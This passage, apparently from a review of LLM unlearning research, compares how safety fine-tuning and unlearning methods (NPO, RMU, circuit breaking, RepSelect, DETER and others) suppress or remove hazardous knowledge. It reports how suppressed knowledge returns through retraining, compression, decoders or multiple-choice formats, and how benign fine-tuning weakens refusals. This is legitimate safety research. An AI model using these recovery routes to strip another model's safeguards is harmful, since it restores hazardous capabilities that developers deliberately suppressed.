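The index is the number of training steps the unlearned model needs to come within a small margin of the original's accuracy, divided by the number a never-exposed model needs. If the unlearned model needs 50 steps and the never-exposed one needs 1,000, the index is 0.05, and much of the old knowledge is evidently still in place. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that a value near 1 indicates that unlearning worked. Related knowledge speeds up both models, so its effect largely cancels out.

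Comparison with a model that never saw the data also shows whether further training revived old knowledge or taught something new. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers forget a set of unusual pictures, such as odd-looking aeroplanes, and accuracy on these fell to around 50%. They then trained the classifiers further on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, and with many of the methods accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training. The retain set alone therefore did not explain the gain, and the forgotten pictures had still been influencing the weights. With typical pictures, the unlearned and never-exposed classifiers behaved alike, because a model that knows ordinary aeroplanes can recognise another one, so the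 comparison works best on pictures that a never-exposed model recognises poorly.

Its greatest weakness is that it needs a never-exposed model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls retraining a modern language model without the forget set computationally infeasible, so most studies rely on substitutes. Without the comparison, relearning time is hard to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody can say whether the number of steps it took for the knowledge to return is small or large.

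Comparing an unlearned model with one never exposed to the material doesn't always give consistent results. In *UNO* (2025), every unlearned image generator relearned less of the forgotten material than the never-exposed model when trained on handwritten digits, but more when trained on photographs of faces. The amount of retraining needed also depends on the tester's method. Feng and colleagues found that language models tended to relearn from fewer examples when these had the same format as the material used for unlearning, so a tester who picks another format may overestimate a model's resistance to relearning.

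Developers can also train a model to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes the delay before a model relearns as a measure of unlearning and, as its title indicates, a method that maximises this delay. A model that has lost the knowledge will relearn slowly, but so will one that still has it and has become hard to train. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence designed to obstruct retraining. When they tried a wider range of training settings, the defended model became as accurate on the held-back facts as the undefended original did after training. A long relearning time is therefore convincing evidence of removal only if testers have tried hard to shorten it, and it is less convincing if the developer trained the model to relearn slowly.

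## Does safety fine-tuning change what a model knows?

Most chatbots go through safety fine-tuning before release. It is meant to change only how a model answers, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge. Any change safety fine-tuning made to what the model knows would be a side effect.

### What the training rewards

Developers usually begin by pairing harmful requests with the reply they want, often a polite refusal, and training the model to make that reply more probable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a first stage of this kind, in which the examples also contain reasoning about the company's refusal policy. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to benign and harmful requests, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

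OpenAI has published the scoring rule behind GPT-5's safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a mark between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and another for keeping to the safety policy, and multiply them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that clearly breaks the policy earns no reward, however useful it is, while a refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative can earn a high reward. The scoring models are given only the request and the final answer, so a model that has learned the dangerous details but leaves them out earns as much as one that never learned them. Not having learned them may even reduce the reward, since full answers to harmless questions in neighbouring subjects score higher.

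Preference training works from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(*p*<sub>better</sub> / *q*<sub>better</sub>) − log(*p*<sub>worse</sub> / *q*<sub>worse</sub>) ] )

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, *q* is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that the frozen copy limits how far the model can move from where it started. If the better answer is a refusal, the loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. As with the unlearning loss, training could lower this loss either by removing the harmful content from the model or by teaching it to open with an apology.

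### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tried to find out whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, strengthens a competing one, or adds a small transformation, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of the old ability. They worked with small models whose abilities they knew.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to count how often letters such as *a* and *b* occur in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a*, as before, and adding one. Several models evidently did this. They no longer reported the number of *a*s, but a linear probe could still read it from their internal activity, and disabling between 5 and 15 neurons (single computing units) restored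 the old answers.

A second experiment is closer to safety training. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, then used three fine-tuning methods to stop the twists. They then trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. The figures are the percentage of stories with a twist, for the stronger of two intensities of fine-tuning.

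| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Method 2 | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Method 3 | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Before retraining, the Method 2 model wrote no more twists than the control, so its stories showed no sign of the old ability, yet it was well ahead of the control after 30 steps. All but one of these percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories. However, the gap at 30 steps appears with every method and at both intensities.

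The wrapper account has limits that are often overlooked now that it is popular. The models were tiny, and stronger fine-tuning sometimes changed more of what the probes could detect. Writing twists is also a writing habit, whereas hazardous knowledge consists largely of facts.

### Stored facts before and after

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared factual knowledge in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from before and after *post-training*, which is all training after pretraining, including safety fine-tuning. They gave each model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one that differed only in the city. They then copied internal activity from the true run into the false run, one place at a time, and recorded where the copy pushed the model towards answering "true". Averaging the results over many pairs gives a map of where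 the model retrieves facts.

For Llama, the maps before and after post-training had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, where 1 is a perfect match. Mistral gave similar results. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which would hide small shifts. Activity copied from the earlier model nearly always worked in the later one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old way of representing facts and added new ones.

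Refusal changed far more. The original Llama declined 21% of a set of harmful requests, and the post-trained versions declined 98% to 99%. Du and colleagues also computed a *refusal direction*, the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. This direction was very different in the original and post-trained models, while the corresponding direction for true and false statements hardly changed.

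Later work mostly agrees about retrieval. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in the same two versions of Llama. The ten late heads that matter most for retrieving an answer had an average effect of 0.118 in one version and 0.117 in the other. The effect of the ten strongest early heads, which carry the user's stated opinion, more than doubled.

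*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, fine-tuning on worked examples added many new internal features and suppressed many old ones, whereas reinforcement learning left most of the old features in place. "Thin wrapper" is therefore probably too simple a description of fine-tuning on worked examples, although suppressing a feature does not necessarily remove a fact.

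The larger gap in Du and colleagues' evidence is that they tested knowledge of cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, which no developer trains a model to withhold. Its survival is therefore weak evidence about facts that the training does target. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions both as open questions and as the usual four-choice test. Both models refused some of the open questions but almost none in the test. On the test, Llama was about as accurate on the questions it mostly refused in open form as on those it never refused.

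If refusal training reduced a model's knowledge of the topics it covers, the models should have done worse on the refused questions. But the study did not compare the models with versions from before safety training, and the refused questions may have been easier to begin with, which would hide a loss of knowledge. Choosing among four options also takes less knowledge than writing an answer.

Other training makes facts easier to recall without adding new ones. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' recall of ordinary facts, and tested them only on facts that had not appeared in the training. Llama's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 30% to 46%. The original models could usually produce the same facts when given 256 attempts per question, so the training had mainly turned rare answers into first answers. After training,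 the models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions they had previously missed in all of 128 attempts, which suggests that they had already held some of those facts.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests measuring this kind of change by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance. On the tasks it examines, that length could be megabytes or gigabytes after pretraining and fell below a kilobyte after post-training. Program length could in principle also measure how much effort a refusal adds.

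### How refusals come and go

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are more alike inside a model than their different reasons suggest. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 sets of closely matched questions in six models. The internal shifts towards the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, on a scale where 1 means identical. They separated mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later.

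If safety training mostly acts on that commitment, later training could disturb it without changing the rest of the model. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues measured how often this happens by fine-tuning eight chat models on ordinary, harmless data. In 84 of the 138 resulting variants, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

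The weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the variants. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 variants, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the weakened models, compared with 87% in those that kept refusing. The probe measures recognition of harm, not stored facts, but this pattern is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning had disturbed the step from recognising a harmful request to declining it.

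### Habits of speech and facts

Developers also use fine-tuning to reduce toxic language, and success there can make suppression look more adequate than it is. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that hazardous knowledge and toxic language need different methods. A variant of RMU, an objective designed for hazardous knowledge, reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. An objective that acted on several layers at once reduced it by 6% to 24%, depending on the model. They connect this with a difference inside the models, where retrieving a fact depends heavily on the words that name its subject and object, while the internal signal for toxicity changes from layer to layer.

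A 2024 study of DPO by Andrew Lee and colleagues found that the components that promote toxic language survived the training almost unchanged. The training made small adjustments elsewhere in the model so that its activity bypassed them. That may be good enough for toxicity, because someone who coaxes an insult out of a chatbot could have written it themselves. The harm depends on how often the model produces insults unprompted. But if someone extracts a hazardous fact even once, they can keep using it without the model.

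The experiments only partly support the distinction. Atil and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and their own method for facts failed on one of them, Llama. After treatment, Llama scored zero on their combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.29 for the untreated model.

### The case for declining

Hazardous knowledge left in a model can be useful, unlike a pollutant left in a field. For example, a model that retains its knowledge of virology can help a vaccine researcher. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one model in two versions, one with safeguards for general use and one with some of those safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners.

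Refusal can also depend on context, though often clumsily. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse might answer one request and decline another for exactly the same information, because only the second sounded malicious. They therefore score answers by their content. OpenAI similarly rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the test became whether an answer would materially help someone do harm. A developer can make such a revision by writing new text and fine-tuning the model again, whereas restoring deleted knowledge would mean teaching it again. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a way to repair weakened refusals without training.

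Crude refusal training also harms a model's performance on harmless questions. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a model of 14 billion weights simply to refuse questions about hazardous biology. Its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, which is far below what guessing would achieve, so the low score mostly reflects refusals. Its average on general-knowledge tests fell from 79.7% to 47.9%, and it declined 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions.

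They then taught the same starting model the hazardous answers as well, tied to a marker that only the provider would use. Without the marker, the model scored 17.9% on the hazardous questions and 74.2% on the general tests, and it declined 33 of the virology questions. Across 24 further runs, models that had kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54). Removing the knowledge might therefore make a model worse at telling hazardous questions from safe ones. The method assumes that the provider keeps the weights private, so it doesn't protect an open-weight model.

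### How far "stabilisation" fits

"Stabilisation" describes the result of safety fine-tuning well. The knowledge largely stays in the model, ordinary users get less of it, and a later change made for another purpose can release it, much as acidification released zinc beneath the plants at Iron King.

The comparison with phytostabilisation fits the mechanism of refusal training less well. Phosphate turns lead into a different mineral, which dissolves poorly no matter who swallows it. Refusal training appears to leave a fact much as pretraining stored it and to change whether the model answers, which depends on the request. Soil chemistry has no close equivalent, and a guarded gate at the edge of the field would be a better comparison. Sequential extraction frees metal in stages, but once Epifantsev and colleagues' models stopped refusing, they answered the previously refused questions about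 as well as the others, with no sign of a second barrier.

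## Do unlearning methods take knowledge out or make it harder to reach?

The most widely used unlearning methods work *in place*, adjusting the trained model's weights with a short round of extra training. Distillation instead trains a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, which takes about as much compute as pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into parts of a model that a developer can remove.

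The common in-place unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget term of their loss. This term depends on the model's outputs or internal activations, not on a measure of what knowledge the weights still contain.

### Making the text improbable

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, by minimising

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of log *p*(*y* | *x*)

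where *x* is a passage or question from the forget set, *y* is what follows it, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to *y*. The hope is that running training backwards will undo it.

Log *p* has no lower limit. Reducing *p* from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers log *p* by as much as reducing it from certainty to one in a thousand, so training keeps changing the model to suppress text it can no longer produce. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple classifier, an already forgotten example keeps changing the model by about the same amount at every step. The paper also tests gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from invented biographies of 200 authors. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen the authors it was meant to forget, then lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

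Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

*L* = average of log *p* on the forget set − λ · average of log *p* on the retain set

This protects other knowledge, but the forget term is the same as before.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term. It takes the loss of direct preference optimisation and drops the better answer from each pair:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (*p*/*q*)<sup>β</sup>)

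As before, *q* is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model and β is a constant. Each training step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

2(*p*/*q*)<sup>β</sup> / (1 + (*p*/*q*)<sup>β</sup>)

At the start, *p* equals *q* and the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 when *p* is a hundredth of *q*, so forgotten examples almost stop contributing. Zhang and colleagues prove, for their simple classifier, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors, whereas earlier methods did poorly with only a tenth to forget.

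All three forget terms depend on the weights only through *p*. A model can therefore keep a fact intact, gain a correction near the output that lowers the score of the right answer, and have a forget term as low as that of a model that has lost the fact. Gao and colleagues' image classifiers "unlearned" a class through changes to the last layer alone, which shows that this can happen in practice. Such a correction is probably also easier to find in training than a way to remove a fact that is spread over many weights. NPO's stability makes this worse in one respect, because its gradient shrinks once the answer has become improbable, even if the fact is still stored in the weights.

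### Scrambling the activity

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU together with the WMDP questions. It acts on **h**, the activity of one chosen layer. Before training, the developer picks a random direction **u** and a size *c*, and keeps both fixed. The two terms are

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖**h** − *c***u**‖² on the forget set

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖**h** − **h**<sub>0</sub>‖² on the retain set

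where **h**<sub>0</sub> is the activity of the original model on the same text and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Every forget-set text should therefore produce the same meaningless activity, while other texts produce what they always did.

If RMU met its forget term perfectly, the chosen layer would carry no information about which hazardous text the model was reading. But the forget term only constrains activity in that layer. RMU retrains a small part of the model and leaves the other weights unchanged, including any in later layers that hold relevant facts. A model can satisfy both the forget and retain terms by recognising the topic and then disrupting its own activity.

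*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small Llama model learned the occupation and university subject of 1,024 invented people, then was made to forget the occupations of 256 of them. The unlearning method RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the same people's university subjects also fell, from 99% to 19%. RMU seems to have blocked whatever the model had learned to say after these names, rather than just the occupations.

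Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in 2024. It has no fixed target, and instead turns the activity on harmful text away from its original direction:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of max(0, cos(**h**, **h**<sub>0</sub>))

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖**h** − **h**<sub>0</sub>‖

The cosine is 1 when the new and old activity point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training fitted the later layers to the old direction, so they can make little use of the new one.

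However, moving a model's activity to a right angle from its original direction does not in itself destroy information. Suppose the activity is only two numbers, (*a*, *b*), and training replaces them with (−*b*, *a*). The new pair is always at right angles to the old one, so the forget term is exactly zero, but anyone who knows the rule can recover *a* and *b*. Real activity has thousands of numbers, and training may not find such a simple rotation, but the forget term can reach zero without any information being lost.

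Li and colleagues (2024) reported that neither linear probes nor hostile prompts could recover the knowledge their method had unlearned. Later that year, in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland took two models that had been unlearned with RMU and trained them on unrelated web text. The models' scores on WMDP biology rose from 15% and 11% to 66% and 72%, close to the original models' scores. Because the text could not have taught the models the answers, Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning had added a filter and left the knowledge in place.

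### What remains inside an unlearned model

By 2026, researchers were looking inside models, as well as at their answers, for material that the models were meant to have forgotten. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into separate features, to find the features for one class of picture, such as birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one. They then applied 12 unlearning methods, strengthened the original model's bird features, copied them into each unlearned model, and counted how many birds it recognised.

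After restoration, models from eight of the 12 methods recognised more than 80% of the forgotten pictures on both datasets tested. One method, which trains the model on random labels, had cut accuracy on birds to 0%, and restoration raised it to 100%. Using a probe, Gao and colleagues had also found the class almost intact after that method.

The test's control, one of the 12 "methods", was the pretrained model fine-tuned again without any bird pictures from the dataset. It also went from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Jang and colleagues explain that the classifier had learned about birds during pretraining on a much larger collection. This is plausible, but it means that a high score can reflect permitted background knowledge.

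The test also supplies the bird features from outside, so it examines whether the later layers still respond to them. A method that resets whole layers stayed at 0%, which the researchers count as deletion. That result could equally mean that the reset layers no longer respond to features the earlier layers still produce. The study is good evidence that many methods leave the later parts of a classifier able to recognise the forgotten class, but weaker evidence about deletion. It did not include language models.

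Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, worked on language models and began with a proof. A model's last step, the decoder, turns the final hidden activity *R* into a score for every possible next piece of text. Let *S* be the sensitive content of the answer, *C* the text so far and *Z* the piece that the model produces. Choose one direction in the hidden activity, and let μ<sub>S</sub> be the average position along it for each value of *S*. With some assumptions about the random variation, two bounds hold:

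*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(μ<sub>S</sub>)/τ²)

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² · Var(μ<sub>S</sub>)

*I* is mutual information again. In the first bound, *N* measures how widely the answers spread along the direction, and τ² is the variance of the noise around them. If the spread is 15 times the noise, the hidden activity holds at least two bits about the answer, enough to pick one out of four. In the second bound, ε measures how unevenly movement along the direction changes the decoder's scores for the possible next pieces. If movement raises all the scores equally, the probabilities do not change, ε is zero, and the output carries no information about *S* through that direction.

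The hidden spread depends on the body of the model, and ε depends on the decoder, so a developer can make the second bound zero without lowering the first. This proves that a model can retain all of the knowledge while revealing none of it in its output, but not that real unlearning methods have this effect.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether unlearned models still held the knowledge by training a new decoder for each layer of several such models. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and answers the models were meant to forget, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The decoder had to write the answer, whereas a linear probe only picks among four options. On WMDP biology, gradient difference, NPO and a simplified form of NPO left almost no hazardous content in the output of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, yet the new decoders recovered a substantial amount. RMU had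 the lowest multiple-choice score, 31% against about 42% for the two forms of NPO, but the decoders recovered more hazardous content from it than from either of them, content that the linear probes of 2024 had evidently been too weak to find.

Part of this leakage could again be background, because a decoder trained on most of a forget set learns what the answers tend to look like, and the comparison is with the original model rather than one never trained on the material. Still, if the methods had erased the material, it would be hard to explain why more of it can be recovered from the layers than from the output.

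The same study proposes a remedy called PARS, which adds the decoders to the training so that the model learns to block them as they learn to extract the forgotten material. The table gives results for a Llama 2 model meant to forget a set of BBC news articles. The scores show how closely its continuations matched the real articles.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on a small part of the forget set |
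|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS was the most resistant method, but much of the text still came back. Even without retraining, when the researchers drew 64 answers to each question about the articles, the measured leakage was 80.6 for PARS and 96.4 for the original model. Training against one kind of probe had made the knowledge less available, but someone could still recover most of it by asking each question many times.

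In a related method called PINT, Shkabrii and colleagues use a forget term that trains the model to reduce the statistical dependence between the last layer's activity and the next piece of text. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, PINT lowered accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to guessing, while the general knowledge score fell by only 0.2 points. A linear probe also recovered fewer forgotten words from a smaller PINT model than from models treated with the other methods. These results show good precision at a realistic model size, but the main experiments do not include retraining, a test that earlier methods with good scores failed.

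### Compression to four bits

To save memory, users often compress a model before running it. The usual form, *quantisation*, rounds each weight to one of a few levels (16 with four bits). If an unlearning method has moved a weight by less than the distance between levels, the weight can round to the same value as it would have without unlearning.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that this will happen to any method that spreads its changes over a whole model. They estimate the largest change that each weight can undergo, on average, before the retain set suffers:

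largest change ≈ √(2*r* / (*n* · *F*))

Here *r* is the damage that the developer will tolerate on the retain set, *n* is the number of weights changed, and *F* is how sensitive the retain set is to a typical weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, with *r* = 0.02, *F* around 1 and *n* = 8 billion (all the weights), the formula gives about 0.0000022. The smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084, which is about 380 times larger. By the same formula, the changes would be as large as that gap only if the developer confined them to about 57,000 weights.

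The measured effect of compression was much milder than this suggests. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP biology and on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | After 4-bit compression (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Gradient ascent, three layers only | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
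| Simplified NPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| MANSU (their own method) | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

Gradient ascent regained five of the 50 points it had lost, and NPO regained none. The largest rebound in the main results was 13 points, for simplified NPO on the cybersecurity questions in another model, Qwen-3-8B. An earlier study by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported that compression could bring back as much as 83% of the forgotten knowledge, so the effect evidently varies widely with the method and its settings.

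If rounding had cancelled every change, the scores would have returned to 76.3%. Some changes probably remained because certain weights were close to the boundary between two levels, where even a tiny change can make rounding move a weight by a whole step. Among billions of weights, enough of these jumps can preserve much of the overall change.

The table's last column points to a more serious weakness. Gradient ascent and simplified NPO lowered scores on hazardous biology to the guessing level, but they also lowered scores on general knowledge to that level or close to it. These models lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and compression was unlikely to restore that ability.

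MANSU addresses the rounding problem in three steps. It first estimates which parts of the network contribute most to the forget-set answers and changes only those parts, which make up about 3% of the weights. Within them, it leaves unchanged the 1% of weights that the retain set depends on most. After training, it enlarges every change too small to survive rounding until the change spans a full level. In all eight combinations of model and test, models treated with MANSU scored lower on the forgotten material after compression than before.

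To check whether the knowledge had gone, Sadhu and colleagues compared how much each connection in the selected part contributed to the answers before and after unlearning:

divergence = Σ |old contribution − new contribution| / Σ |old contribution|

A score of zero means that the route to the answers is intact. MANSU scored 1.14 on WMDP biology in Llama, which indicates that the old route no longer worked as it had. But simplified NPO scored 1.43 while wrecking the model, so a high score can reflect general damage, as the researchers acknowledge. The score also doesn't show whether training could build a new route from what is left.

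After unlearning with MANSU and compression, Llama still answered 39% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 58%, where guessing would give 25%. MANSU's change was therefore only partial. It survives compression, but the main experiments do not test whether it survives retraining.

### Editing where retraining does not reach

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) make the strongest case for in-place unlearning. They start by asking why unlearning is so easy to reverse, a question the other methods leave open.

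A model's activity varies between hazardous texts, more along some directions than others. Sondej and colleagues ranked these directions for WMDP biology. The highest-ranking ones carried general content, such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the". The top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation on the retain set. Material specific to the forget set, such as the name of one virus strain, appeared further down.

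They then looked at where training changes the weights. Of the changes within the directions they analysed, common unlearning methods put 33% to 41% into the top 50 directions, and retraining on hazardous text put 34% there. Both were therefore rewriting the same shared features, which would explain why unlearning harms other knowledge and why retraining reverses it so quickly.

RepSelect keeps its changes out of those directions. A temporary add-on to the model first learns the forget set, to bring the unwanted material to the surface. The method then calculates a gradient-ascent update but does not apply it yet. It finds the 512 strongest directions in that update and weakens each one:

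**a**′ = **a** − Σ (1 − *s*<sub>min</sub>/*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) (**a** · **v**<sub>*i*</sub>) **v**<sub>*i*</sub>

Here **a** is the activity that goes into the update, **v**<sub>*i*</sub> is one of the 512 directions, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its strength and *s*<sub>min</sub> is the strength of the weakest one. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest keeps 1% of its share. RepSelect treats the other side of the update the same way, changes the weights once and discards the add-on.

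The next table shows the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each piece of the correct answer on held-out WMDP biology questions. The retraining in the second row used other hazardous facts from the same field, much as in Deeb and Roger's test.

| Test | Original (%) | NPO (%) | RepSelect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any further change | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| After retraining on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
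| After retraining on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| After retraining on unrelated text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| After 4-bit compression | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

Retraining on the unrelated text that had undone RMU in 2024 had no effect on RepSelect. Retraining raised the original model's score by less than a point, so it taught little about the held-out questions, and the RepSelect model's rise from 2.0% to 3.8% is probably mostly old knowledge returning. After retraining, the RepSelect model scored 23% of the retrained original's level, compared with 88% for NPO. Retraining designed with knowledge of how RepSelect works recovered less than ordinary retraining, and worked examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing. With RepSelect, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 63.8%. Across three models and five sets of material, the reduction that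 survived retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five other methods.

That comparison somewhat overstates RepSelect's advantage. Each method had to stop once it had changed the model's behaviour on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and NPO had hardly unlearned anything by then, so its 14.8% reflects weak forgetting more than a rebound. The test was therefore repeated with looser limits. The other methods stayed above 11% after retraining, while RepSelect fell as low as 0.5%, although at that point the model's general knowledge score had dropped from 71% to 49%.

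Every method was also tuned against the same kind of retraining used to test it, so all the reported results are somewhat optimistic. RepSelect was much less effective on a habit than on facts. When Llama had to unlearn replies that encourage cruelty to animals, the probability of such replies rose from 12.8% to 17.8% after retraining. In that part of the study, the lasting reduction could be as small as 13%.

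Several things remain untested. The retraining used a few hundred short texts, far fewer than a determined group could collect, and the largest model had 16 billion weights. Nobody applied Reisizadeh and colleagues' layer-by-layer decoders to a RepSelect model, though these had found remaining knowledge in an RMU model that passed a weaker probe. After retraining, word overlap between freely written answers and the correct answer was 28.3% for the original model and 16.9% for the RepSelect model. Even a wrong answer about viruses shares some words with the right one, and no model that had never seen the hazardous material was tested for comparison, so 16.9% could be what such a model would score or well above it.

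### Making further training harder

Another family of methods aims at the retraining itself. One in-place version, sharpness-aware minimisation, rehearses an attempt to restore the knowledge during unlearning:

minimise over θ: max over small δ of *L*<sub>forget</sub>(θ + δ), plus the retain term

The inner step finds a small change δ to the weights θ that would restore as much of the forgotten material as possible, and the outer step adjusts θ so that even this change fails. Two of the 2026 studies combined this method with NPO and found little benefit. On the news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured 41.3 after retraining, against 41.5 for NPO alone. On WMDP biology, Sondej and colleagues measured 15.6%, slightly worse than NPO's 14.8%. Retraining moves the weights much further than one small step, which may be why training against that step helps so little.

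*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) achieved far more resistance by starting earlier. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models on text with medical material filtered out, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and interleaved this with gradient ascent on what the model should not learn. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. At a billion weights, the treated model needed more than 20 times as much as one trained only on filtered text. The method also made the knowledge harder to acquire than unlearning after pretraining did. But it can't be applied to a model that has already been pretrained, and a model with a billion weights is small.

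On Chundawat and colleagues' index, a filtered model should score about 1, because it is close to a model that was never exposed to the material, and DETER's model would score above 20. DETER's model did not lack 20 times as much knowledge as the filtered one, so its extra relearning time must come from being harder to train on that subject.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that two sets of weights can contain the same information about a subject and still respond differently to training, because the response depends on how the output changes as the weights change. The paper also reports that changing how an unfiltered model's weights encode its behaviour, which took little compute, reproduced the resistance that had seemed to come from filtering. A model that lacks the knowledge may therefore still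 relearn it quickly.

These methods resemble the reserve of limestone that Chaney and colleagues recommend for heavily polluted soil. The limestone delays the return of acidity regardless of how much metal the soil contains, and it can run out. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) seeks the same protection against abilities that a model has not yet acquired, so there is nothing to remove.

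### Stabilised or removed?

Gradient difference, NPO and RMU behave like stabilisation. They reduce the hazardous knowledge users can get from a model, but much of it remains available to new decoders or returns after modest retraining. Gradient ascent on its own does the same when applied lightly and ruins the model when applied heavily. Circuit breaking probably belongs in this group, since its objective allows the model to keep all of the knowledge, but none of the 2026 experiments described here tested it.

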